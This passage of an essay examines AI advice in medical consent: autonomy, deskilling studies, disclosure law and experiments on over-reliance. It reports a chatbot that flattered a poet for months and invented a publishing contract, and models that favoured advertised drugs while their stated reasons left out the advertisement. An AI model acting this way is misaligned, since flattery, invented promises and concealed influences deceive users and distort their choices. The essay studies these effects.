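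Ji's most striking case is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems. A chatbot praised them for months, promised him a publishing contract with a 100,000 yuan advance, and told him where to meet an agent. The contract and the meeting were invented. This was plain misinformation, and most theories of consent could explain what went wrong. Ji's other example illustrates the idea better. A student chooses computer science because AI makes it look valuable, while AI is also automating the simpler programming tasks that beginners used to do. However, a human careers adviser could have given the student the same false confidence.

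Ji doesn't show that programs create this illusion more often than people do, but he gives a good reason why it may harm some users more than others. Someone with few trusted advisers and little money may have nothing to compare a recommendation with and no way to recover from a bad one. Ji wants AI systems to state what they cannot determine and which values their advice assumes, and to suit the advice to the user's circumstances. He also wants institutions to record the assumptions behind a recommendation and to give people a second chance when it seriously misleads them.

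The woman's percentages could create this kind of illusion. They cover how often a tumour spreads and how often surgery does lasting harm, but not what it would be like to live with an untreated tumour for ten years, or how the harm might change what she cares about. A surgeon who quotes the same percentages leaves out the same things, so Ji's objection isn't specific to machines. A program that could discuss those ten years with her might even give her a better sense of what she was choosing.

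The bioethicist Søren Holm makes a narrower criticism in the slides for a lecture, *AI in medicine: a threat to personal autonomy?* He distinguishes liberty, the options open to a person, from autonomy, her freedom to choose among them. If a hospital builds AI into all its scanners, a patient may be unable to get a diagnosis without it. She has less liberty, even if she chooses autonomously among the options that remain. Whether she should have a right to refuse AI is part of the wider question of control.

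Holm thinks that advice nobody can explain lowers the quality of a choice, but that the choice can still be autonomous. He thinks a program creates a problem for autonomy when it ranks patients' interests in a fixed order and reliance on it limits which options patients hear about. The woman's program would do this if its ranking led doctors to stop offering watching as an option to patients who might prefer it.

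### What reliance may do over time

These objections concern a single choice. Another worry is that relying on machines will make people less able to choose later. Someone might decide well with a program's help for years but gradually lose the ability to decide without it. A program might also mislead her once without affecting her abilities.

*Can AI be Consentful?* uses the term "autonomy trap" for consent that reduces a person's later control over her own life, even though giving it was an exercise of autonomy. The argument concerns people who let companies use their data for AI. For example, someone who shares her financial history may help build a system that later rates her as a poor risk and makes it harder for her to borrow or find housing.

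A patient who let her hospital's program follow her for years might face a similar trap if its predictions came to determine which treatments her doctors offered. But valid consent often closes off later options. The woman's consent to surgery is valid even though she cannot have her organ back. The trap must therefore involve something more, such as a loss she could not have foreseen or an arrangement she cannot leave. Steinberg's argument about systems that change after people agree to them already covers much of this.

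The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes autonomy as a capacity for self-rule with two parts, authenticity and agency. Authenticity means having values and motives that are one's own and not the product of manipulation or deception. Agency means having the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices. Both depend on competence, including the ability to understand, plan and regulate oneself, and the report raises the concern that routinely handing mental work to AI could weaken that competence.

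The report's evidence is suggestive but limited. In a study of 666 people, those who used AI tools more tended to score lower on a self-reported scale of critical thinking. People who think less critically may use the tools more, so this doesn't show that the tools caused the difference. The report also cites evidence that people sometimes accept wrong suggestions, especially when correcting them takes effort. It notes that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy for people who use AI, little access to data on real use, and few long-term studies. It says the idea that individual losses might add up to wider social effects is highly speculative.

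Allen and colleagues discuss the same worry under the name "autonomy atrophy". They compare it with Socrates' complaint in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would weaken people's memory. Writing may have done so, but its benefits were far greater. They argue that what matters is how well people decide with the technology, and that losing some unaided skill may be acceptable. Their argument is most convincing for skills such as explaining a procedure clearly, where a program can do the work and others can check the result. It is less convincing for the ability to work out what one cares about, because a patient who has lost that ability can't easily tell whether the program is doing it well.

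### Evidence from colonoscopy

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, sets out the results. The researchers compared how often doctors working without the software found at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can turn into cancer, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

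Nineteen experienced doctors performed 1,443 of these procedures. They found adenomas in 28.4% of those done before the software arrived and 22.4% of those done afterwards. The rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the fall as 6%. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

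The study was observational and didn't randomly assign doctors or centres to use the software, so it can't establish that the software caused the fall. Differences in patients or season, or a trend already under way, could explain some or all of the fall. The study also covered only one country and two short periods.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and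 fell to 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients and doctors, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

Both studies may be right. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work during a period when doctors were using the software in other procedures, whereas Pedersen and colleagues measured it after doctors had stopped using the software. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have barely relied on the software, since it didn't improve their results. In that case, we can infer little from their stable performance about doctors who do rely on it.

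The Norwegian study also can't rule out a modest lasting loss among the less experienced doctors. Some of them did few procedures in the last phase, and all had gained experience by then, which could have hidden a decline. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline after the software arrived, but that study has the same problem. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better results in the later colonoscopies of trainees who had learned with such software, but they studied only six doctors. Together, these studies make a short-term loss plausible among experienced doctors who regularly work with AI, but they don't show a permanent one.

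They also measure doctors' skill at spotting growths rather than patients' ability to choose. The connection with patients is indirect. As Holm points out, a doctor who has lost skill, or who defers to the software, brings less reliable judgment to a decision the patient shares. If the woman's doctor could no longer estimate the danger of her tumour without the program, he would be less able to notice that 12% was wrong for her. None of these studies tests whether patients who rely on AI become worse at deciding what they want.

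### Findings that would favour each side

Researchers could test much of the dispute about single choices by giving patients one of two versions of a consent program. Both would contain the same facts, but the questions in one would dwell on the danger of a spread and those in the other on living with lasting harm. If most patients chose whichever option their version favoured and sincerely gave its arguments as their own reasons, this would support Berzuk and colleagues and show that satisfaction and a good explanation are poor signs of an autonomous choice. If patients' choices instead followed priorities they had described in detail beforehand, whichever version they used, the supportive view would look much stronger.

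To test whether relying on AI advice weakens people's abilities over time, researchers would need to randomly assign some people to use it for a year or more, then compare how everyone handled a new decision without it. The critics would gain support if the users understood less, found it harder to say what mattered to them, or accepted bad advice more readily than the others. If the users did as well or better, the critics' worry about lost ability would be hard to defend. A decline that disappeared after a few weeks would matter mainly to people who suddenly lost access to the advice.

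No such result would settle the philosophical question of whether a helpful adviser is part of a person's reasoning or only an influence on it, but few practical decisions depend on the answer. Allen and colleagues say the benefits they describe remain valuable either way. Hospitals would also have reason to remove slanted questions in both cases.

### Each side's verdict on the woman's choice

Wilkinson and Levy would object that the woman had too little support in making her choice, because nobody asked whom she usually talks to about serious decisions or helped her work out how much she would mind lasting harm. They would not object merely because she relied on her doctor and a program. They would have accepted a request that her doctor decide for her, but she made none.

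Ji would probably say that the patient drifted into surgery because a recommendation made a difficult choice look settled. Holm would say she could still choose autonomously, though less well than if someone had explained the advice. He would object more strongly if the program's ranking had kept her from hearing about the option of watching. Berzuk and colleagues would need to know whether the program had shaped what she wanted without her realising it. The program had little opportunity to do so, because it made only a single recommendation, which her doctor passed on.

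The two sides would disagree more sharply if the hospital responded by giving her a conversational program to use for two weeks before the operation. Wilkinson and Levy could see this as a clear improvement if she could question the program, discuss it with people she trusts and go back to her doctor. Berzuk and colleagues would have more reason to worry, because two weeks of conversation would give the program far more opportunity to change how much she feared each outcome.

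## Must people be told that a machine advised them, and how it works?

A patient must know that a program was involved before she can ask whether it steered her. The woman in the invented case heard a recommendation from her doctor, who may or may not have told her that software produced it. If he didn't, she had no reason to ask how well the software works for patients like her.

### Cohen's reading of American consent law

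*Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) begins with a case very like hers. A doctor recommends removing a patient's cancerous prostate and carefully explains the benefits and risks, but she doesn't mention that a program analysed his health record and recommended surgery over watching the tumour. Cohen, a Harvard law professor, asks whether the doctor obtained informed consent. His best reading of American case law is that doctors are generally not liable for failing to tell patients that a program helped form a recommendation.

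He reaches this conclusion partly by comparing AI with three kinds of dispute at the edges of consent law. The first concerns a doctor's experience. In *Johnson v Kokemoor* (1996), a surgeon had little experience of the difficult brain operation that left his patient severely paralysed. Wisconsin's supreme court held that the jury could hear about his inexperience, because a reasonable patient would have wanted to know about it before agreeing. The second concerns substitute surgeons. In *Perna v Pirozzi* (1983), New Jersey's supreme court held that a surgeon commits battery if he operates on a patient who consented only to a colleague. The third concerns money. In *Moore v Regents of the University of California* (1990), California's supreme court held that, when seeking consent, a doctor should have disclosed his financial interest in research on his patient's cells.

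None of these cases matches the woman's exactly. The surgeon's inexperience mattered in the Wisconsin case because it made the operation riskier, so the nearest equivalent is a program known to do badly for patients her age. A program resembles a substitute surgeon only if it has in effect taken over a decision that she thought her doctor was making. The cases about money would help her if the hospital had bought the program to save money.

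Cohen thinks courts might be more willing to find a duty when the patient asks about AI, when the program is especially opaque, when it has an outsized role in the decision, or when its purpose is to cut costs rather than improve care. He isn't certain they would even then. He also notes that it can be hard to tell how large a program's role is. A doctor may be free to ignore a recommendation on paper but have to justify doing so to a committee, or find that the insurer will pay only for the treatment the program ranked first.

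### Textbooks, colleagues and machines

A surgeon's advice draws on lectures, journal articles, conversations with colleagues and experience with recent patients, and he doesn't have to list these sources for the patient. If he has considered a program's output along with them and stands behind the recommendation, it's hard to see why he should mention the program and not the journal articles. Mentioning the program may even lead a patient to reject good advice merely because software contributed to it. In the Consent-GPT survey, people judged the same conversation less favourably when they thought a machine had conducted it.

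This argument works well for a program that reminds a doctor about drug interactions, but less well for the woman's program, which produced advice about her in particular. Her program is more like a specialist who read her scans and told her doctor to operate. Most doctors would mention the specialist, if only because the patient might want to ask how he reached his view. The textbook comparison seems to apply if her doctor could have given the same advice, with reasons, without the program, because the program is then one of his sources. Otherwise he is presenting the program's advice as his own, and she will overestimate how many people have thought about her case.

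The comparison fails completely when no clinician reviews the output. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* describes software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania and similar settings. Its main selling point is that clinics can use it without a trained reader, so it may classify patients with nobody checking the result. Nobody tells these patients that a computer read the X-ray or how often it is wrong, and they have no formal way to ask for a person to look. Disclosure can be useful even in a clinic with no radiologist to give a second reading on the spot, because a patient who knows that software cleared her, and that it misses some cases, has a better reason to come back if she is still coughing in a month.

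Patients may also have an interest in knowing who has influenced the software. HealthDay's *AI Health Advice Can Be Influenced By Drug Advertising, Study Warns* (2026) reports an experiment that gave 12 AI models the same clinical cases with and without a drug advertisement just before them. The models chose the advertised drug 48% of the time with the advertisement and 35% of the time without it. The advertisements did not make them recommend treatments that lacked evidence, so a doctor checking the answers for mistakes would probably have found none. The problem is quite close to the one in *Moore*, except that the doctor may not know about the commercial interest. If only doctors had a duty to disclose, patients might then not be told, so the company running the chatbot would have to disclose the advertising.

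### What the law now requires

Legislators have since created some duties that Cohen did not find in the case law. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It would cover a chatbot that the woman used at home but not software that only her doctor sees. The Act will also require organisations to tell people when they are subject to decisions made or assisted by high-risk systems, but only for listed uses such as credit scoring, recruitment and the triage of emergency patients. Most medical software counts as high-risk because it is a regulated medical device, not because its use is listed, so this duty would usually not apply to a program like the woman's. The Act's requirements for medical devices start only in August 2028, according to Santangelo,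 De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*.

Italy has gone further with Law 132 of 2025, which gives patients a right to be informed when AI is used in their care and leaves treatment decisions to doctors. The provision is short and doesn't specify how much detail a doctor must give. A doctor who told the woman "we also used some AI" might comply without helping her.

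In the United States the answer depends on the state. Ulizio, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, report that Texas Senate Bill 1188 requires health workers to disclose any use of AI for diagnostic purposes and to review the records that AI generates. The statute counts recommendations about a course of treatment as diagnostic use, so the woman's doctor would have to tell her. California's Assembly Bill 3030 covers messages about a patient's health that a clinic writes with generative AI. The clinic must say that AI wrote the message and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. With this exception, California accepts a version of the textbook argument, unlike Texas.

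Where no statute applies, ordinary consent law decides. In Britain that means asking whether the program's role is material under the test from *Montgomery*.

### What patients say they want

The most direct evidence comes from small studies. For *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, Stroud, Minteer and colleagues (2025) ran online discussions with 42 American patients about AI in heart care. Twenty-eight (66.7%) said it was important or very important for their care team to tell them about every use of AI. Thirty-one (73.8%) said the same about having the provider explain any decision based on an AI result, and 33 wanted labels for AI software. In the discussions, participants stressed the importance of being told about AI when it was critical to the provider's decision.

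These patients came from a registry of research volunteers, and 34 of the 42 had at least a bachelor's degree. The discussions took place in October and November 2022, when few people had used a chatbot like today's. Patients in general might care less about being told, or they might now regard AI as too ordinary to mention.

Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, surveyed 51 Belgian men with prostate cancer that had not spread. They asked about a hypothetical program that would help decide whether a man needs a biopsy. In the survey, 45.1% were willing to use such a tool in their own care, 45.1% were unsure and 9.8% were unwilling. In interviews with 16 patients, many saw AI as a support for the physician. Some wanted more information so that they could stay involved, while others preferred to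 rely on the doctor.

Patients who were content to leave the program to their doctor still need to hear about it. They were content because they assumed that a doctor would check it and answer for it. One patient insisted that there "has to be a physician behind it". If a hospital's doctors mostly approve whatever the program suggests, these patients have been misled about what they were relying on, and they are the ones least likely to ask.

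Professionals and patients may also disagree about whether to notify patients. Clinicians and patient advocates differed on this in focus groups that Ulizio and colleagues held with 19 people at Houston's Texas Medical Center. Only two patient advocates took part, so the study shows little more than that the disagreement exists.

None of these studies tested whether knowing about AI would change what patients decide, which is what usually makes a fact material. People can want to be told because it seems respectful, even if they would choose the same treatment. Still, adding a sentence takes little time. Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics*, propose one sentence saying that an AI system will assist and that a human remains responsible, then a plain-language label that takes 30 seconds to read, and further detail for anyone who wants it.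 A clinician would then ask the patient to say in her own words what the AI adds and where its limits are. They estimate that this would take 60 to 90 seconds, but offer no patient data showing that it works. This approach would suit both groups of Belgian patients better than a long form, since those who want to leave matters to the doctor could stop after the first sentence.

### What the woman could use

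Telling the woman "how it works" could mean telling her how the program works in general, how reliable it is for people like her, or why it gave this particular output. These kinds of information would help her to very different degrees, though they are often treated as one demand for transparency.

Knowing how the program works in general would help the patient least, for the same reason that patients needn't know how an anaesthetic works. Sometimes no one can explain it anyway. Cohen quotes the legal scholar Nicholson Price, who distinguishes programs whose developers cannot explain how the software reaches its conclusions from those whose developers will not. The difference matters to a hospital, which can refuse to buy from a secretive company, but it doesn't help a patient with a tumour.

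Reliability figures are far more useful, provided they apply to the patient. Suppose a program gives the right answer for 90% of patients overall, and women over 60 make up a tenth of them. If it were right for about 93% of everyone else, it could reach 90% overall while being right for only 60% of these women. The overall figure would be true but would badly mislead a woman over 60. One of Stroud and colleagues' participants wanted to know that "people like me" had been represented in the tests. Li and colleagues give the example of a doctor saying that a system is 97% accurate overall but less reliable for patients over 75.

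The figures also have to be about the program she is dealing with. The Jewish Chronicle's *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* reports a 2026 study in which AI models correctly advised against unnecessary tests and treatments in 94.6% of cases. Where medical guidance is disputed, though, chatbots gave sharply conflicting advice on identical cases. They recommended unnecessary tests at rates ranging from below 10% to 80%. Telling a patient that "an AI" was involved therefore gives her almost no idea how far to trust it. She, or at least her doctor, needs to know the program's name and its record.

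An explanation of the program's output would help the patient if it included something she could check. A list of the facts it used would let her notice that her record gave the wrong tumour size, or that nobody had entered her occupation. She might also learn that the program would have recommended watching a slightly smaller tumour, so its recommendation was a close call. She would most want to know how it weighed the risk of the cancer spreading against the risk of lasting harm from treatment.

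But a stated reason helps only if it is the real one. When the models in the advertising experiment chose the advertised drug, their justifications included 53% of the advertisement's claims, yet only 30% of the responses mentioned the advertisement as a factor. HealthDay quotes the lead researcher as surprised by how reasonable the answers often looked. A patient who asked such a chatbot for its reasons would usually have received a sensible argument that left out the advertisement's influence. Her doctor could also leave out his own motives, but a court can question him about them.

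### The European right to "meaningful information"

European data protection law gives people the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes certain decisions about them by automated means alone. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in February 2025, in Case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet indicated that she could not afford it.

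The court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. A complex formula, or a description of every step of the calculation, would not be enough, because she couldn't understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then balances the company's interest against hers.

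The ruling is mostly about why the program gave this output. It would help someone find a mistake in her data, or see what she would need to change to get a contract. It doesn't clearly entitle her to know how often the agency's scores are wrong for people like her, which may matter just as much if she wants to contest the refusal.

The woman with the tumour may not have this right, because her surgeon decides whether to operate. However, in a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can be an automated decision if whoever receives the score draws strongly on it. A hospital that sent every patient above some level of risk for removal might fall under that rule, but a surgeon who considers the recommendation and sometimes rejects it probably wouldn't. The AI Act adds its own right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions, but it is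 tied to the same list of uses, which leaves out most medical devices.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

A patient with a right to an explanation still needs one that helps her notice when the advice is wrong. Experiments on doctors give mixed results. In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and X-rays. Without help, they were right 73% of the time. The researchers then showed them AI predictions, and those from deliberately biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers also highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had led to the prediction, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two falls was not statistically significant. The highlighting sometimes pointed to parts of the image unrelated to the illness, which clinicians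 could have treated as a warning, but most evidently didn't.

Written evidence should be easier to check than a highlighted X-ray. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment with a model that cited passages from its sources. Forty-six licensed physicians each answered 16 questions about skin conditions, which gave 736 paired decisions. The model's answers or citations were wrong on some questions, and the invitation to take part had not mentioned this. The physicians became more accurate with the model's help, but they also relied on it when it was wrong.

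The researchers left out the 11.3% of eligible questions for which the model cited more than five passages, which made checking easier than it might be in a clinic. The model answered 86.4% of the remaining questions correctly. A physician who reads every passage such a model cites will usually find nothing wrong, and it would be natural to become less careful.

Explanations can sometimes reduce this kind of error. Vasconcelos and colleagues, also in 2023, had people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made participants less likely to follow wrong answers when the task was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. The X-ray highlights may have done so little because clinicians still had to read the X-ray to know whether the prediction was right.

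The woman can quickly check whether the program has her age and tumour size right, but not whether removal is best for tumours like hers. A well-written paragraph arguing for removal might just make her more confident. So hospitals that want explanations to protect patients should start with a short list of the information the program used about each patient and what it left out. Explanations can serve other purposes, such as showing respect or letting an outside expert investigate a complaint, and the experiments aren't evidence against those uses.

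### Whether people who consult a chatbot end up better informed

Many patients now look for explanations themselves. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of these users, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* describes studies in which users felt that chatbots improved their understanding of their symptoms.

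The best test of whether they are right is a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios in which someone falls ill at home. Participants chose one of five responses, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right response to each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Three groups each used a chatbot running on a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

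Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, which used an ordinary search instead, did no worse at choosing a response and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

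Bean and colleagues traced where the knowledge was lost. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the model. One reason was that people didn't tell them enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the user's first message left out important information, and the user added it later in only seven of those 16. The models also gave inconsistent answers. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

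Participants also had trouble picking out the right answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The participants were imagining an illness and had only a small payment at stake. People with real symptoms might describe them more fully, or might be too frightened to read carefully. The models date from 2024 and are well behind the best ones. The researchers expected newer models to score higher on medical tests, but doubted that this would carry over to real users, since the models they tested had also done well without users. When they replaced the human participants with a language model playing the patient,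 the simulated patients did better than the people had, and their scores did not predict how well people would name conditions in a given scenario. A company therefore can't show that its chatbot informs real patients by testing it on simulated ones.

Evidence on newer models is thinner. The closest thing to a replication is a trial with 6,360 participants that finished in July 2025, listed in a trial registry as Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. It compared ordinary internet search with a chatbot, which Veeva's listing of the trial identifies as DeepSeek. The registry entry describes the trial's design but not its results.

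Other studies test newer models without users. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* covers 16 ChatGPT models, each of which assessed 45 cases ten times. The most accurate model was right 78% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. *CARE-Bench* cites a 2026 study in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated it in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. Such results may depend partly on how the testers asked the questions, and they don't show what a user would have done next.

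Two studies suggest that chatbots might better inform people who already have some relevant knowledge. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 medical students, half of whom could use a language model. Those with access identified the right main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. The students presumably knew which details mattered and could tell a plausible suggestion from a poor one, whereas Bean and colleagues' participants went wrong at these steps.

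TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings* describes the other study, in which 98 patients talked to Google's AMIE chatbot before an urgent appointment in 2025 while clinicians monitored the conversations. The chatbot asked about symptoms and medical history, so patients didn't have to guess what was relevant. No conversation had to be stopped for safety, though the clinicians clarified something in five cases and the researchers found one invented claim. Patients rated the chatbot's explanations highly, but Bean and colleagues' results are a good reason to also test what patients learned from them.

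*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators should judge a patient-facing chatbot by whether the interaction supports appropriate decisions in the patient's circumstances, rather than by the model's knowledge. The same standard makes sense for a single consultation. If the woman tells her surgeon that she has gone through everything with a chatbot, he still doesn't know whether she has heard of watching as an option or what she thinks lasting harm would mean, but he can ask her.

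## Do people weigh machine advice or simply follow it?

Suppose the surgeon asks the woman why she chose removal, and she answers that the program recommended it. She might have weighed the recommendation against everything else she knew and found it convincing, or she might have accepted it without thinking it over. Her answer would be the same either way. Researchers who study advice can rarely see how people reach a decision either, but they can give people advice, knowing whether it is right or wrong, and count how often people follow it.

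### Two kinds of error

Over-reliance means following advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice when it is right. Researchers can measure both as shares:

- over-reliance = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice received
- under-reliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice received

A person who follows every recommendation has 100% over-reliance and no under-reliance, and a person who ignores every recommendation has the reverse, but neither has to judge any advice. Someone who judges advice with any skill follows right advice more often than wrong advice, so the gap between those two rates is more informative than either rate alone. A frightening warning might cut over-reliance by making people reject everything, without making them better at spotting mistakes.

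These measures work only for questions with a known right answer. The program's 12% estimate isn't wrong merely because a particular tumour never spreads, and whether removal is right for the woman depends partly on what she values. Experiments can measure how well people detect factual or diagnostic errors that could affect her decision, but they can't measure whether the decision itself is right.

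### Advice that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The researchers randomly assigned 121 participants to work alone and let the other 238 consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

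Participants with access to the chatbot used it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time, a difference of only about 13 percentage points.

People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when the researchers had set it to be right and 31.5% when they had set it to be wrong. These figures include puzzles on which people didn't consult it. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people working alone, and their confidence was not significantly lower when the chatbot had been wrong more often. People who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and people who did well on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

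Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, in which a person adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny and treats it as her own. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which she deliberately hands over part of a task and keeps thinking about the rest. The contrast is useful, but the experiments couldn't observe it directly. The researchers counted a case as surrender when a participant consulted the chatbot and followed a wrong answer, and as offloading when she rejected a wrong answer and solved the puzzle. A participant who thought it over, decided the chatbot was better at such puzzles than she was, and copied its answers for that reason would have counted as surrendering.

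### When following everything works better

Whether these people should have trusted the chatbot less depends on how often an adviser is right, and most people who consult one don't expect it to be wrong half the time.

Suppose that each question has only two possible answers, so that anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer. If the adviser is right with probability p, people who follow advice at the rates in the experiment are right with probability

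0.927p + 0.202(1 − p).

The first term covers cases where the adviser is right and participants follow it, and the second covers cases where the adviser is wrong and they reject it. Someone who always follows the adviser is right with probability p. Participants do better than that only if they reject more wrong answers than right ones, which requires 0.202(1 − p) > 0.073p, or p below about 73%.

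People who follow advice selectively get 64% of answers right when the adviser is right 60% of the time, and 89% when the adviser is right 95% of the time. In the second case, they would do better to follow all of the advice.

People had to write in their answers to the real puzzles, so they could reject a wrong answer and then give a different wrong one. Shaw and Nave pooled three experiments with 1,372 participants. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it in 73.2% of cases, rejected it and solved the puzzle in 19.7%, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1%. If rejections succeeded at the same rate in the first experiment, the break-even point there falls from 73% to about 67%.

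The break-even point also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If following a wrong recommendation did three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, always following would be better than following selectively only if the adviser was right more than about 89% of the time. If rejecting a right recommendation did three times as much harm as following a wrong one, the break-even point would fall to about 48%. An unnecessary operation might well be worse for some patients than a delayed one, so a patient has more reason to scrutinise a recommendation to operate than a film recommendation.

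A high rate of over-reliance therefore doesn't show, by itself, that anyone made a defective choice. A patient with no medical training who follows a well-tested program may be doing the most sensible thing she can. Shaw and Nave themselves accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be optimal. Deferring can also be her own choice. Faden and Beauchamp allow a patient to authorise her doctor to make all her treatment decisions, and she delegates in the same sense when she knowingly lets a program decide for her. Deferring would be a poor choice, though, if she had no reason to think the program was reliable. And it would hardly count as delegation if she never noticed she was leaving the decision to the program.

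### Learning which adviser to trust

People could learn whether to trust an adviser by watching how often it is right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether they do, in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an adviser that the researchers had told which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right for some participants, and always wrong or right half the time for others. The fifth conversation tested how far participants would follow the adviser. The researchers warned participants that it might be wrong and told them to think critically.

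The third experiment, with 420 students, had the clearest result. The researchers randomly decided which students would learn the correct answer after each conversation. For the fifth conversation, they chose the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average) and told the language model GPT-4.5 to argue for the wrong answer. Among students who had received feedback, 67% of those whose model had always been right gave up their correct answer, compared with 21% of those whose model had always been wrong. Among students without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

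Students could learn how reliable the model was only when someone told them the right answers. Without that feedback, four wrong arguments in a row did not measurably reduce the model's influence on the fifth question. In a similar experiment, also without feedback, students rated an always-wrong model as wrong more often than an always-right one, but the two models persuaded them equally often. The students seem to have had some sense that the first model was unreliable without acting on it.

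Feedback also didn't make students good at spotting a bad argument. The 67% who followed a previously reliable model gave up their own correct answer. They had learned how much to trust the adviser, and apparently relied on that instead of judging its advice. This usually works well with a reliable adviser, but it leaves people vulnerable in cases the adviser handles badly. A surgeon who had seen the woman's program succeed with hundreds of common tumours might follow it just as readily on a rare one.

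Some students in the third experiment received only a one-line message stating the model's answer. Of these students, 17% accepted the wrong answer to the last question, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. A chatbot that can reply to objections seems considerably harder to resist than a bare recommendation like the one the woman received through her doctor.

The fourth experiment compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisers. Participants agreed with the model's answer after 83% of conversations and with the human's after 65%. The model had this advantage from the first conversation, before anyone knew how good either adviser was. But the human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge, and about half the time they had to argue against their own answer. Their messages were also much shorter than the model's. GPT-5 was more convincing than strangers arguing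 assigned positions, but we can't infer that patients would believe a chatbot over their surgeon.

Combining the four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people resist false arguments mainly when they already feel sure of the truth. Participants who had been 90% confident in their first answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to change their minds when the model argued for the truth than when it argued for a falsehood. For participants who had been 50% confident, there was almost no difference. This is a problem because people mostly ask for advice about things they don't know.

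### Giving up "I don't know"

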